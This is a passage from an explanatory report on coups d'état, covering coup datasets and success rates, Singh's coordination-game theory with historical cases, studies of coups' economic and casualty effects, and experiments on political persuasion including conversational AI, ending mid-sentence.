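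*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) presents the Coup Agency and Mechanisms data, which cover only coups by military officers and require ten days in power. The paper compares its totals with those of the political scientists Naunihal Singh and Erica De Bruin, and with a list by Monty and Donna Marshall. The longest-running count is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a wider definition and runs to early 2026.

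| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, original | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2024 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Coup Agency and Mechanisms | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
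| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The updated totals for Powell and Thyne come from the working paper *coups and regimes*. A companion paper, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, dates the 245 successes to 1950–2024. The count is still changing. Powell provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

The agreement on a success rate near one half is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams built on one another's lists. Albrecht and colleagues, for example, started from Powell and Thyne's list, removed 34 events and added 37. The Marshalls' lower rate comes mostly from counting more failures. Failed coups are harder to identify than successful ones, because there is no change of ruler and it takes judgement to decide whether shooting at a barracks was a coup attempt.

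Coups are also rare and concentrated in certain countries. The 491 attempts are spread over more than 12,000 country-years, so on average a country had about a 4 per cent chance of one in a given year. But eleven countries account for 154 of the attempts. Bolivia had 23, and all 13 of Venezuela's failed.

### Battle, election or coordination game

In *Seizing Power*, Singh asks why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh set out to replace two older answers.

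One view is that a coup is a battle. In his coup handbook, Edward Luttwak stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill, and expects the more competent side to win. Singh objects that the two sides belong to the same nation and want to rule it without wrecking it. A side that starts to lose usually surrenders or runs. This fits Powell and Thyne's observation that most coups are bloodless.

Singh interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and for their soldiers'. This is evidence against the view that a coup is like an election among officers, in which each backs the side he agrees with.

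His own answer is that a coup is a coordination game. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, he models it on a standard game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. In the invented payoffs below, officer A wants the coup to win and officer B wants the government to survive. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

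| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A backs the government | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the officers choose different sides, their men shoot at one another and both get nothing, so each must guess what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability an officer assigns to the other joining the coup. A does better by joining if 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 40 per cent. B does better by joining if 2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 60 per cent.

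Suppose A and B both put the coup's chance of success at 30 per cent. Both stay loyal, although A hopes the coup will win. If something raises their estimates to 70 per cent, both join, although B would prefer the government. This can happen without anyone changing their preferences or gaining weapons.

This is why a broadcast can matter more than troops. Suppose two of an army's 100 battalions rebel. If the plotters win over a third battalion, most other commanders will not hear of it, and those who do have little reason to revise their estimates. A radio announcement reaches the commanders of all 98 other battalions at once, and each knows that the others are listening too. McMillan and Zoido thought evening television affected protesters in Peru in the same way.

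The wording of the broadcast also matters. In Good Authority's summary of Singh's account, plotters should announce that they have already won, that almost the whole military is with them and that any resistance is minor, rather than spend airtime on their grievances. The claim may be false when they make it and true an hour later, because officers have acted on it. In terms of the contest function, the announcement reduces the share of the army that the defenders can mobilise. Soldiers who simply obeyed one commander, as Forethought imagines for military robots, would not choose sides based on what they expected others to do.

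The same mechanism can defeat a stronger force. The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup included the heads of the security apparatus and had far more power than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off the attack on the parliament building.

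### One hundred and twenty men in Accra

The Ghanaian coup attempt of April 1967 shows how far a tiny force can get. Lieutenant Samuel Arthur led about 120 men of a reconnaissance squadron from Ho to the capital, Accra, against the National Liberation Council, the military junta that had overthrown President Kwame Nkrumah the year before. They took the broadcasting station, attacked the seat of government and killed General Emmanuel Kotoka, one of the junta's leaders. The army had more than 10,000 men, so Arthur had roughly one per cent of it, and the state had paid for his soldiers and their vehicles.

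According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh thinks the plot nearly worked because the rebels controlled the messages. Senior officers could not tell how large the rebellion was and held back from opposing it, in what Singh calls the "fog of coup". The plot ended when mid-ranking officers loyal to the junta confronted and arrested the plotters.

Beth Rabinowitz, who wrote the review, finds this an odd case for Singh to claim as support, because loyalty mattered more than messaging in the end. But it does support part of the theory. The 120 men could not have held off the army in a battle, and for some hours they did not have to fight one. They failed to turn their opponents' hesitation into support, perhaps because a lieutenant who claims to speak for the whole army is hard to believe.

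### Objections to Singh's theory

Orbach, a historian who has written on plots in Germany and Japan, accepts much of the theory but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. He also objects that Singh's data start in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

In July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. While Hitler's fate was unclear, assurances that the whole army had joined swayed many others. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations, and once Joseph Goebbels announced that Hitler was alive, even supporters deserted. Both sides had assumed from the start that soldiers would not follow a coup while he lived. The game can model this by including ideology in the payoffs. An officer who gets 10 from a surviving regime and 1 from a successful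 coup will join only if he is more than 91 per cent sure that others will. Ideology therefore determines how convincing the plotters must be, and in Nazi Germany they could hardly have been convincing enough.

In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers under junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some senior generals sympathised, and undecided officers seemed ready to join. The emperor, a civilian authority whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and after that nobody whose support mattered could back them. The order was effective because of what officers believed about the emperor, though Singh could reply that it was just the most effective announcement available.

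In Turkey's failed coup of 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, broadly in line with Singh's theory. But they did not capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who addressed the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party denounced the coup. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer monopolise information in a modern country. They would need allies in the media before they start, which makes a coup more like an election campaign than Singh allows and increases the resources it requires.

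Rabinowitz also cites Turkey, but she grants that for Singh the quality of the message matters as well as control of the channel. Singh attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup in Venezuela to a garbled message. But if every failure can be put down to a poor message, no failure counts against the theory. Singh's statistics do not fully remove this doubt. He finds that coups by senior officers succeed more often and takes this as evidence that generals coordinate better, but generals usually command more troops too, so we would expect the same pattern if battles decided coups.

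### Rank, captured leaders and rival forces

Coups by regime insiders succeed much more often than coups by outsiders. Albrecht and colleagues separate plotters who already belong to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a junta, from officers who do not, whom they call combat officers. The elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and the combat officers in 29 per cent, an average of 1.3 and 3.4 attempts per success. The classification of officers depends on their relationship to the regime, not their rank. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt counts as a combat officer's coup, but his 1954 coup counts as an elite one because by then he sat on the junta.

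Coup attempts also succeed more often when the plotters capture the ruler, as Matthews (2025) finds in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, using data on coups from 1950 to 2017. Part of this correlation may exist because well-organised plotters are better both at capturing presidents and at the rest of the coup. Matthews also finds that plotters are less likely to capture a leader who has set up a presidential guard.

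A guard of this kind is one form of *counterbalancing*, in which a ruler divides armed power among rival forces such as guards, militarised police and militias. De Bruin studied counterbalancing in 110 countries for her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) and concludes that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who use it. But regular soldiers resent the rival force, which can provoke new attempts, and a coup that meets armed resistance can turn into a civil war. Counterbalancing changes the payoffs in the coordination game, because a guardsman whose pay and privileges depend on the president has much less to gain from joining the winners than a regular officer has.

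Niger's coup attempt in August 2026 had little in its favor. The rebels were junior officers and soldiers from the front against jihadist groups, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reports that state media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". They attacked the presidential palace, the airport and state television, which went off the air for just over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Au pays* (2026). Officers elsewhere could infer from the outage that something was wrong, but not who was winning. Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, stayed in command, and his Presidential Guard and Russian troops from the Africa Corps retook the air base by early evening.

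allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) notes that Niger's presidential guard had long had better equipment and safer postings than regular units, which were losing men at the front. Abdourahamane Tiani had commanded the guard for twelve years when he used it to overthrow the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023. A ruler who sets up a guard to counter his army gives the guard's commander a pivotal position.

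### Coups with a foreign sponsor

Foreign governments have sometimes paid for coups, and budgets are available for two declassified American cases. Powell and Thyne count the overthrow of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, in 1953 as a coup because Iranians carried it out, though they think it probably would not have happened without the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). According to the agency's internal history, written by Donald Wilber, who helped plan the operation, the CIA's director approved $1 million in April 1953 for its Tehran station to spend on bringing Mosaddeq down. A detailed plan that summer put the cost at $285,000, of which Britain was to pay a little under half. A million dollars was less than one part in 300,000 of American output and a few hundredths of one per cent of Iran's.

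In 1954 the CIA set out to remove Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, with an initial budget of about $3 million, roughly a third of one per cent of the country's output. It armed about 480 exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, who made little headway. A clandestine radio station that claimed to be inside the country reported rebel columns that did not exist. Guatemalan officers declined to fight because they feared that the United States would invade if they won, and they pressed Árbenz to resign. Singh's theory fits this case well, except that the American threat behind the broadcasts was real.

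These budgets leave out most of what made the money effective. Iran's monarch, the Shah, signed the order dismissing Mosaddeq, army officers carried it out, and a British-led boycott had already cut off most of the country's oil income. The first attempt failed and the Shah fled, but crowds and soldiers succeeded a few days later. The CIA then immediately gave the new government $5 million, five times the original budget. In Guatemala, the most valuable asset was the threat of an invasion by American forces, who never had to land.

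The cost of a successful coup should include the cost of failed attempts. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. In 25 of them, or 39 per cent, a government that the United States backed came to power. At that rate, if each attempt cost $3 million, each success would cost about $7.7 million. The real average was higher, because some of the failures were long and expensive insurgencies. Backing armed rebels failed far more often than backing coup plotters or political parties, so people who already had a place inside the state again had the advantage.

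### Rich democracies

Hardly any of this evidence comes from rich democracies. Europe had 12 of the 457 attempts that Powell and Thyne count, and four of those succeeded, not all in rich or democratic countries. By contrast, Good Authority reports that Singh found at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000 in 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 per cent in Latin America.

Researchers disagree about what makes coups likely. According to *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016), John Londregan and Keith Poole argued that low income is almost a necessary condition for a coup, while others replied that slow growth matters more than poverty. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt tested 66 proposed causes by running over three million regressions on monthly data from 164 countries, and found that slow growth, earlier coups and other political violence were the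 most reliable predictors. Plotters have little reason to expect others to join them in a country where the economy is growing steadily and no one remembers a coup.

Spain's failed 1981 coup is one of the few cases in a fairly prosperous democracy. About 200 Civil Guards, members of a militarised police force, stormed the parliament and held the cabinet and deputies at gunpoint, and tanks moved into the streets of Valencia. The other generals were waiting for word from King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief, whom the plotters had not captured. He appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed by the next day.

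There have been too few attempts to estimate a success rate for countries of this kind. South Korea's failed attempt in 2024 would be a useful addition, but it does not qualify because it was a self-coup.

### Why one half is not the odds

A success rate of 50 per cent does not mean that a small group picked at random would have an even chance. Plotters choose when to strike, and most never do. Gassebner and colleagues write the choice as a sum. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the gain from success and *C* the (negative) result of failure, the plotters act when

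*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

is better than their present situation. If success is worth 10, failure −10 and the present 0, they strike only when *p* is above 50 per cent. If failure means a firing squad, worth −30, they wait for 75 per cent. An officer who expects to be arrested next week, and so values his present situation at −8, will take a 10 per cent chance. The rate in the datasets therefore reflects what plotters stood to gain and lose as much as how hard it is to take a state.

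The distortion can be large. Suppose that 100 groups of discontented officers each have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in a coup and another 900 each have a 2 per cent chance. If only the first 100 act, the recorded success rate will be about 50 per cent, while the average chance across all 1,000 groups is 6.8 per cent. Dividing the resources used in an attempt by the recorded rate would then underestimate the resources an average group needs per success by a factor of about seven.

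The Cline Center's dataset lists 880 realised and attempted coups, along with 281 conspiracies that were stopped before anyone acted. Counting those conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54 to 41 per cent. The dataset still leaves out every plan that the plotters dropped or hid successfully. It may also include some plots that never existed, since governments invent them to justify repression, which is why Powell and Thyne exclude conspiracies.

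Nearly all the people in these records already held posts in the state. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identified who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. They found that soldiers led most of them, with senior officers the largest group, and that civilians led only a few. This is partly because of how coups are defined. Powell and Thyne require plotters to belong to the state apparatus, so they excluded 153 cases of rebel fighting, 43 popular protests, 25 assassination attempts, and 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries. Their dataset therefore cannot be used to estimate an outside group's chance of taking a state.

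## Economic and casualty statistics after coups

Economists can match lists of coups with national accounts to see whether output changes when a government falls. This tests the third step of the argument that a takeover needs few resources, which is that someone can take control while national totals such as output barely change. The main difficulty is that coups tend to happen in bad economic times, so a country might have grown slowly even without the coup.

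*Political Fragility*, an IMF working paper by Aya and Tucker (2026), combines Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts with World Bank data for 213 countries from 1970 to 2023. There were 308 coup attempts in that period, of which 148 succeeded. Output grew by just over 1 per cent on average in years with an attempt, against 4.0 per cent in the same countries at quieter times. But growth had already slowed to 2.7 per cent in the year before the attempt, so about 1.3 percentage points of the roughly three-point gap existed before the attempt.

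A recession also raises the probability of a coup attempt in the following year by 47 per cent, according to *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, which models coups in autocracies. For a country with the average 4 per cent chance, the probability rises to nearly 6 per cent.

Economic crises precede some coups and follow others. Bjørnskov (2022), in *Coups and Economic Crises*, notes that soldiers overthrew elected governments in Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976 after serious recessions had begun. In El Salvador, the economy shrank for years after the 1979 coup, and income per head did not return to its 1978 level until 1995. That decline is hard to attribute to the coup alone, because a civil war began soon afterward and lasted until 1992.

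### Four ways to isolate the effect

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, used data from 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Low income may cause coups and coups may cause low income, so they accounted for both effects at once. They found little evidence that coups affected later income growth. They did find that further coups were more likely after a first one, which is the "trap" of their title.

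Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, compared successful and failed coups between 1955 and 2001. Countries where a coup failed have usually been through a similar crisis to those where one succeeded, so they make a better comparison than countries where nobody tried. He measured growth in income per head from the year before each attempt to ten years after it, adjusting for differences in income, past growth, military spending, unrest and previous coups.

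Meyersson also separated coups against democracies from the rest. In an autocracy a coup often just replaces one ruler with another, whereas in a democracy it usually brings new and less democratic institutions. He counted a country as democratic if it had been a full democracy in at least one of the previous five years. In that group, income per head grew about 14 per cent less over the period after a successful coup than after a failed one, or roughly 1.3 percentage points less each year. In autocracies it grew about 8 per cent more after a successful coup than after a failed one.

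The result for democracies held up in most of his checks. He matched countries that had coups with similar countries that did not, based on five years of earlier income and other factors, and found losses of about the same size. The gain in autocracies disappeared in some of the matched comparisons and turned into a loss in others.

Comparing successful coups with failed ones measures the effect of success on growth only if whatever decides the outcome has no separate effect on growth. Meyersson argues that chance often decides it, but some of his examples are closer to good preparation. Admiral Montero, a Chilean officer loyal to President Salvador Allende, was the main obstacle to the 1973 coup, and the plotters reportedly cut his telephone lines and sabotaged his car. Plotters who prepare that well may face a weaker state or govern differently from others, and it is hard to say which way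 this would bias the estimate.

Aya and Tucker used entropy balancing, which gives more weight to the non-coup years that most resemble coup years. Life expectancy averaged 56 years where coups occurred and 67 where they did not, and reweighting lowered the second figure to 57. It also brought trade, natural-resource income, population growth and the number of earlier coups close to matching. On this comparison, a coup attempt lowered growth by 2.3 points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five years.

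The same-year figure ranged from 1.2 to 3.6 points in the other tests. The lowest estimate came from dropping years of extreme growth, and the highest from controlling for IMF growth forecasts. Controlling for forecasts helps separate the coup's effect from that of a recession forecasters already expected, but not from that of a sudden shock that they missed and that also provoked the coup.

*Uncertain Times* (Grier, Grier and Moncrieff, 2025) reports the largest estimate. Five years after a successful coup, income per head was 10 to 12 per cent lower, and the gap had not begun to close. The paper uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in income after a coup with the change over the same years in countries without one. The design is "doubly robust", meaning that it combines a model of how income would have developed without a coup with a model of which countries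 have coups, and gives the right answer if either model is right.

A loss of 10 per cent in this sense need not mean that anyone became poorer than before. Suppose income per head in a country is $1,000 before a coup and $1,050 five years later, while in similar countries it rises from $1,000 to $1,170. The country's national accounts would show only slow growth, yet its income per head is about 10 per cent below what it would have been without the coup.

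| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Londregan and Poole | Coups and income growth, 1950–1982 | Little or none |
| Meyersson, democracies | Successful and failed coups, 1955–2001 | About 14% less growth per head over a decade |
| Meyersson, autocracies | Successful and failed coups, 1955–2001 | About 8% more, but fragile |
| Aya and Tucker | Years with an attempt and similar years without, 1970–2023 | 2.3 points in the same year, about 5 over five years |
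| Grier and colleagues | Countries with a successful coup and countries without | 10–12% lower income per head after five years |

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Meyersson compares successful coups with failed ones, so the estimate leaves out any damage that both cause. Aya and Tucker compare coup attempts with no attempt, and find that failed coups lower growth too. They estimate a larger loss from successful coups, but the difference is not statistically significant.

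The use of failed coups as the comparison may explain the odd result for autocracies. In Meyersson's matched comparisons, failed coups against autocrats led to lower growth, while failed coups against democracies had no clear effect. Successful coups in autocracies could therefore appear to help growth only because failed ones hurt it. Aya and Tucker find a loss in the first year, whereas Meyersson finds a slight gain from success in that year, then a loss that builds up and is still there after fifteen years. This difference in timing may also come from the comparison, since countries where a coup failed go through much of the same disruption in the first year.

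The two studies' results differ more for democracies. Aya and Tucker put the same-year loss at 2.9 points in countries that had been democratic and 2.5 points in autocracies. Over five years, democracies lost 2.8 points, less than autocracies did. None of these differences was statistically significant, because few coups since 1970 were in democracies. Aya and Tucker also count failed attempts, which would dilute the effect in democracies if failed coups do little harm there. Meyersson's finding is the better evidence on *successful* coups against democracies, but it rests on only 98 attempts, including failed ones, in 35 countries.

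Meyersson also found almost no effect when he pooled all regimes, so Londregan and Poole may have been averaging losses in democracies with small gains or no effect elsewhere. Their data also end in 1982 and cover far fewer years than later researchers had.

Repeated coups account for much of the lasting loss. In 36 of the 148 cases where a country in sub-Saharan Africa had a coup in a given year, it had another in the year before or after. When Aya and Tucker excluded cases in which another coup followed within five years, the lasting effect disappeared. This suggests that a seizure of power that nobody contests afterwards may have little effect on output after the first year or so. It doesn't prove that coups are harmless in the long run, because the test leaves out the countries that the first coup destabilised.

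### Investment and sanctions

Aya and Tucker estimate that investment growth was 14.3 percentage points lower in coup years, and household consumption growth was 2.3 points lower. Consumption took slightly more off total growth than investment did, because it is a much larger part of the economy. Imports fell by more than exports, which offset part of the loss in growth. Grier and colleagues attribute most of the loss to lower investment, along with a weaker rule of law and more repression.

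Bjørnskov examined more than 1,200 economic crises that began between 1950 and 2019. He thinks the damage from a coup depends partly on whose support the new ruler needs. Military rulers need to keep soldiers content with a larger budget, whereas civilian autocrats tend to buy the support of well-connected firms with subsidies and protection from competitors. A coup that changes the ruler's supporters can therefore change economic policy a great deal. In his data, mainly successful coups raised the risk of a crisis, especially those that ended in civilian autocracy.

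Foreign governments cause some of the economic loss after a coup by imposing sanctions. Countries faced new kinds of sanctions in 19 per cent of coup years and 6 per cent of other years. Aya and Tucker found that growth was 1.4 percentage points lower after a coup without financial sanctions and 4.3 points lower after a coup with them. Some of that gap may exist because governments punish the bloodiest or most disruptive coups, which would have hurt growth anyway.

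Meyersson's estimates and Aya and Tucker's main estimates use Powell and Thyne's list, which includes only open attempts to remove a ruler. In those cases, foreign governments knew whom to punish, and investors knew that something had happened. A ruler who gained the same control through bribes or legal changes might avoid much of the reaction, as the recovery of Peru's output after 1992 suggests. Both sets of estimates therefore probably overstate the effect of an unnoticed takeover on growth in its early years.

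### Deaths during and after coups

De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, collected data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half were fatal. The median number of deaths is therefore zero, and the average depends on a minority of violent cases.

De Bruin found less bloodshed when senior officers led the coup than when junior officers or enlisted men did. Coups against military rulers were also less violent than coups against civilian dictators. She explains that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and tend to fare better after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to the end. Both findings fit Singh's view of coups as coordination games, since people who can tell early who is winning have little reason to fight.

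Turkey's failed coup of 2016, among the bloodier coups of recent decades, killed about 250 people, not counting the plotters. About 400,000 people die in Turkey each year, so the coup raised that year's deaths by less than 0.1%. Worldwide, about 60 million people die each year, about 240,000 times the coup's toll.

Coups rarely lead to mass death, and when they do, the killing comes afterwards. In October 1965 a group of Indonesian officers killed six generals and failed to take power. The army blamed the communist party, and over the following months soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people. That was about 1 per cent of the world's deaths in a year, and a very large addition to Indonesia's own. Spain's civil war began in 1936 as a coup that succeeded in only part of the country, and it killed around half a million people in a population of about 25 million.

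De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, estimates that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. The share of coups that lead to civil war is much smaller. Lists of civil wars from 1945 to the end of the century typically have around 130 entries, and a quarter of those is about 32. Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 233 failed. Based on these figures, about 7 per cent of all attempts, or 14 per cent of failures, led to civil war. The counts use different definitions and slightly different years, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

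A rough figure of 7 per cent fits De Bruin's conclusion in her later book that coup attempts are not particularly likely to cause civil war, as summarised in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. The risk is higher where the ruler has set up an armed rival to the regular army. She also finds that coups against such rulers are no more violent than others. Both findings can hold if a rival force makes little difference to the typical attempt but gives the losing side of a few attempts the means to keep fighting.

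A coup will probably kill almost no one, but it has a small chance of killing a very large number of people. The average death toll can therefore be far from the toll of any single coup. If ten coups kill nobody and an eleventh starts a war that kills 100,000 people, the average is about 9,000 deaths per coup.

### From national totals to world totals

Even a country's own output figures are a poor guide to whether it has had a coup. Output fell in 32 per cent of the coup years in Aya and Tucker's data and in 16 per cent of the others. Suppose that 4 per cent of country-years have a coup attempt, as in Powell and Thyne's data. Out of 10,000 country-years, 400 would have an attempt, and output would fall in 128 of them. Output would also fall in 1,536 of the other 9,600, so only one fall in thirteen would come in a coup year.

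Ordinary growth also varies a great deal, with nine tenths of the annual rates in the data between −4.1 and 11.1 per cent, so a loss of 2.3 points in one year is easy to mistake for the effect of a bad harvest or a fall in export prices. The loss Meyersson found is easier to see because it accumulates. If a country falls about 14 per cent behind similar countries over a decade, economists are very likely to notice, whatever they think caused it. A successful coup against a democracy will therefore usually show up in national statistics, but only after several years, by which time the new rulers may be secure or may already have left.

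Financial markets react to coups long before annual output figures show the effects. Balima, in *Coups d'état and the foreign exchange market*, cites the 5 per cent fall in the Turkish lira during the failed coup of 2016, the currency's biggest fall since 2008. The lira fell on the same night that rebel soldiers appeared in the streets.

Multiplying a country's percentage loss by its share of world output gives the loss as a percentage of world output. The table applies three of the estimates to countries of different sizes.

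| Country's share of world output | 2.3% loss | 5% loss | 11% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.085% (a $100 billion economy) | 0.002% | 0.004% | 0.009% |
| 1% | 0.023% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 25% | 0.58% | 1.25% | 2.75% |

*Loss as a share of world output.*

Turkey's economy is a little over 1 per cent of the world's. If a coup there reduced its growth by a total of five percentage points over five years, world output would be about 0.05 per cent lower at the end, or 0.01 per cent a year. Even without coups, world growth varies by far more than that. Between 2012 and 2019, a fairly calm period, the IMF's figures ranged from about 2.8 to 3.8 per cent a year.

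Revisions to estimates of world growth are also much larger than the effect of a typical coup. In January 2023 the IMF estimated that the world economy had grown by 3.4 per cent in 2022, but its 2026 figure for that year is 3.8 per cent. The 0.4-point difference is eight times the total five-year loss from a coup in a country with 1 per cent of world output. Nobody could detect such a coup from gross world product, even years later, when the national loss had become obvious.

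Most countries that have coups have much smaller economies than Turkey. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, a 2.3 per cent loss is $2.3 billion, so it would take about 51 such coups in the same year to lower world output by 0.1 per cent.

The United States is the only country that produces about a quarter of the world's output. A loss there of 2.3 per cent in the first year after a coup would lower world growth by nearly 0.6 points, and a cumulative loss of five points would lower it by 1.25 points in all. Economists would certainly notice, but they could not tell from the world total alone whether the cause was a coup or an ordinary American recession. World growth slowed by somewhat more than 0.6 points in 2019, when no major economy changed regime.

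The 25 per cent row is also the least reliable, because the estimates behind it come mostly from poor countries and no economy of that size had a coup in the period they cover. Aya and Tucker found somewhat larger losses in low-income countries than elsewhere, which would make five points too high for the United States, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the other hand, the calculation could be too low because it assumes that the rest of the world carries on as before. A crisis in American banks helped push the world into recession in 2009, and a struggle for control of the American government could spread through trade and finance in the same way.

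## Experiments on political persuasion

A faction that wins an election by persuading voters takes over the government without violence or lost production. The change would not show up in national totals, so persuasion could be the least visible route to power if it takes few resources. Political scientists who run experiments on campaigns mostly report *minimal effects*, meaning that campaign contact and political messages change few votes in contested general elections.

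### Campaign contact and advertisements

The best-known evidence comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). In a field experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters to visit, telephone or write to, and researchers later compare how those voters and the rest say they will vote. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero in general elections. They then ran nine more with Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to American trade unions. These increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and their average effect was also zero.

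Kalla and Broockman describe two exceptions to the average effect of zero in general elections. First, campaigns that contacted voters long before election day changed some minds, but the change faded before the vote. Second, campaigns gained votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding persuadable people. In one state, Working America ran early experiments to learn who responded, then concentrated on those voters. According to Kalla and Broockman, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. Contact can also work in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where a party label does not tell people which side to choose.

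Small averages might hide large effects on some voters or in some races. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested for this with 59 experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The experiments used 49 real advertisements and 34,000 people, and a control group saw a non-political advertisement. On average, a political advertisement moved people's intended vote by less than one percentage point. The effect was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in battleground states and elsewhere, and in the primaries and the general election. Participants watched the advertisement in a survey and answered soon afterwards, so the effect on someone half-watching television a month before the vote is probably even smaller.

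### Russian accounts in 2016

A foreign government can also campaign under false names. Before the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, used social media accounts to pose as Americans. According to a US indictment of February 2018, the wider project's budget was more than $1.25 million a month by September 2016, including some work aimed at Russians and at other countries. A year at that rate comes to $15 million, compared with the about $2.4 billion that candidates and outside groups spent on the presidential race.

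Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote against Hillary Clinton. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

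The study's 1,500 participants were too few to detect a shift of a few tenths of a point, and it covered only Twitter, one of the platforms that the agency used. It also did not cover Russian military intelligence's theft of Democratic Party emails, which needed few people. If any part of the Russian effort changed the result, the stolen emails are more likely to have done so than the false accounts, because newspapers and broadcasters that American voters already followed reported on the emails.

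### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent with little support in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9 per cent. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president published intelligence documents alleging a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The documents described some 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid Georgescu's promoters $381,000 in a month. They also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and compared the operation with Russian ones elsewhere. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second.

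The documents contained much stronger evidence of undeclared promotion than of Russian direction. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, then reported that tax investigators had linked the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, to one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu. The party had apparently paid for general messages about voting, which others used to benefit him. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu in September 2025 with complicity in an attempt to overthrow the constitutional order, which he denies.

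The known payments were about a millionth of Romania's annual output. Georgescu finished some 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so if the payments alone put him in the second round, each of those votes cost about a dollar. That is implausibly cheap compared with any experimental estimate. Either the operation cost far more than investigators found, or most of his voters had their own reasons to want an outsider. The rerun in May 2025 favours the second explanation. The authorities had barred Georgescu, and George Simion, a nationalist who campaigned as his ally, took 41 per cent in the first round but lost the second to Nicușor Dan.

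Even so, somebody who wanted to disrupt a national election got that result when the court cancelled the vote, and Romania went five more months without an elected successor to its president. Disrupting an election may take far fewer resources than winning one.

### Conversations with AI

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports a study in which 19 language models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The models raised the average rating by 9.4 points, which does not mean that 9.4 per cent of people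 changed sides.

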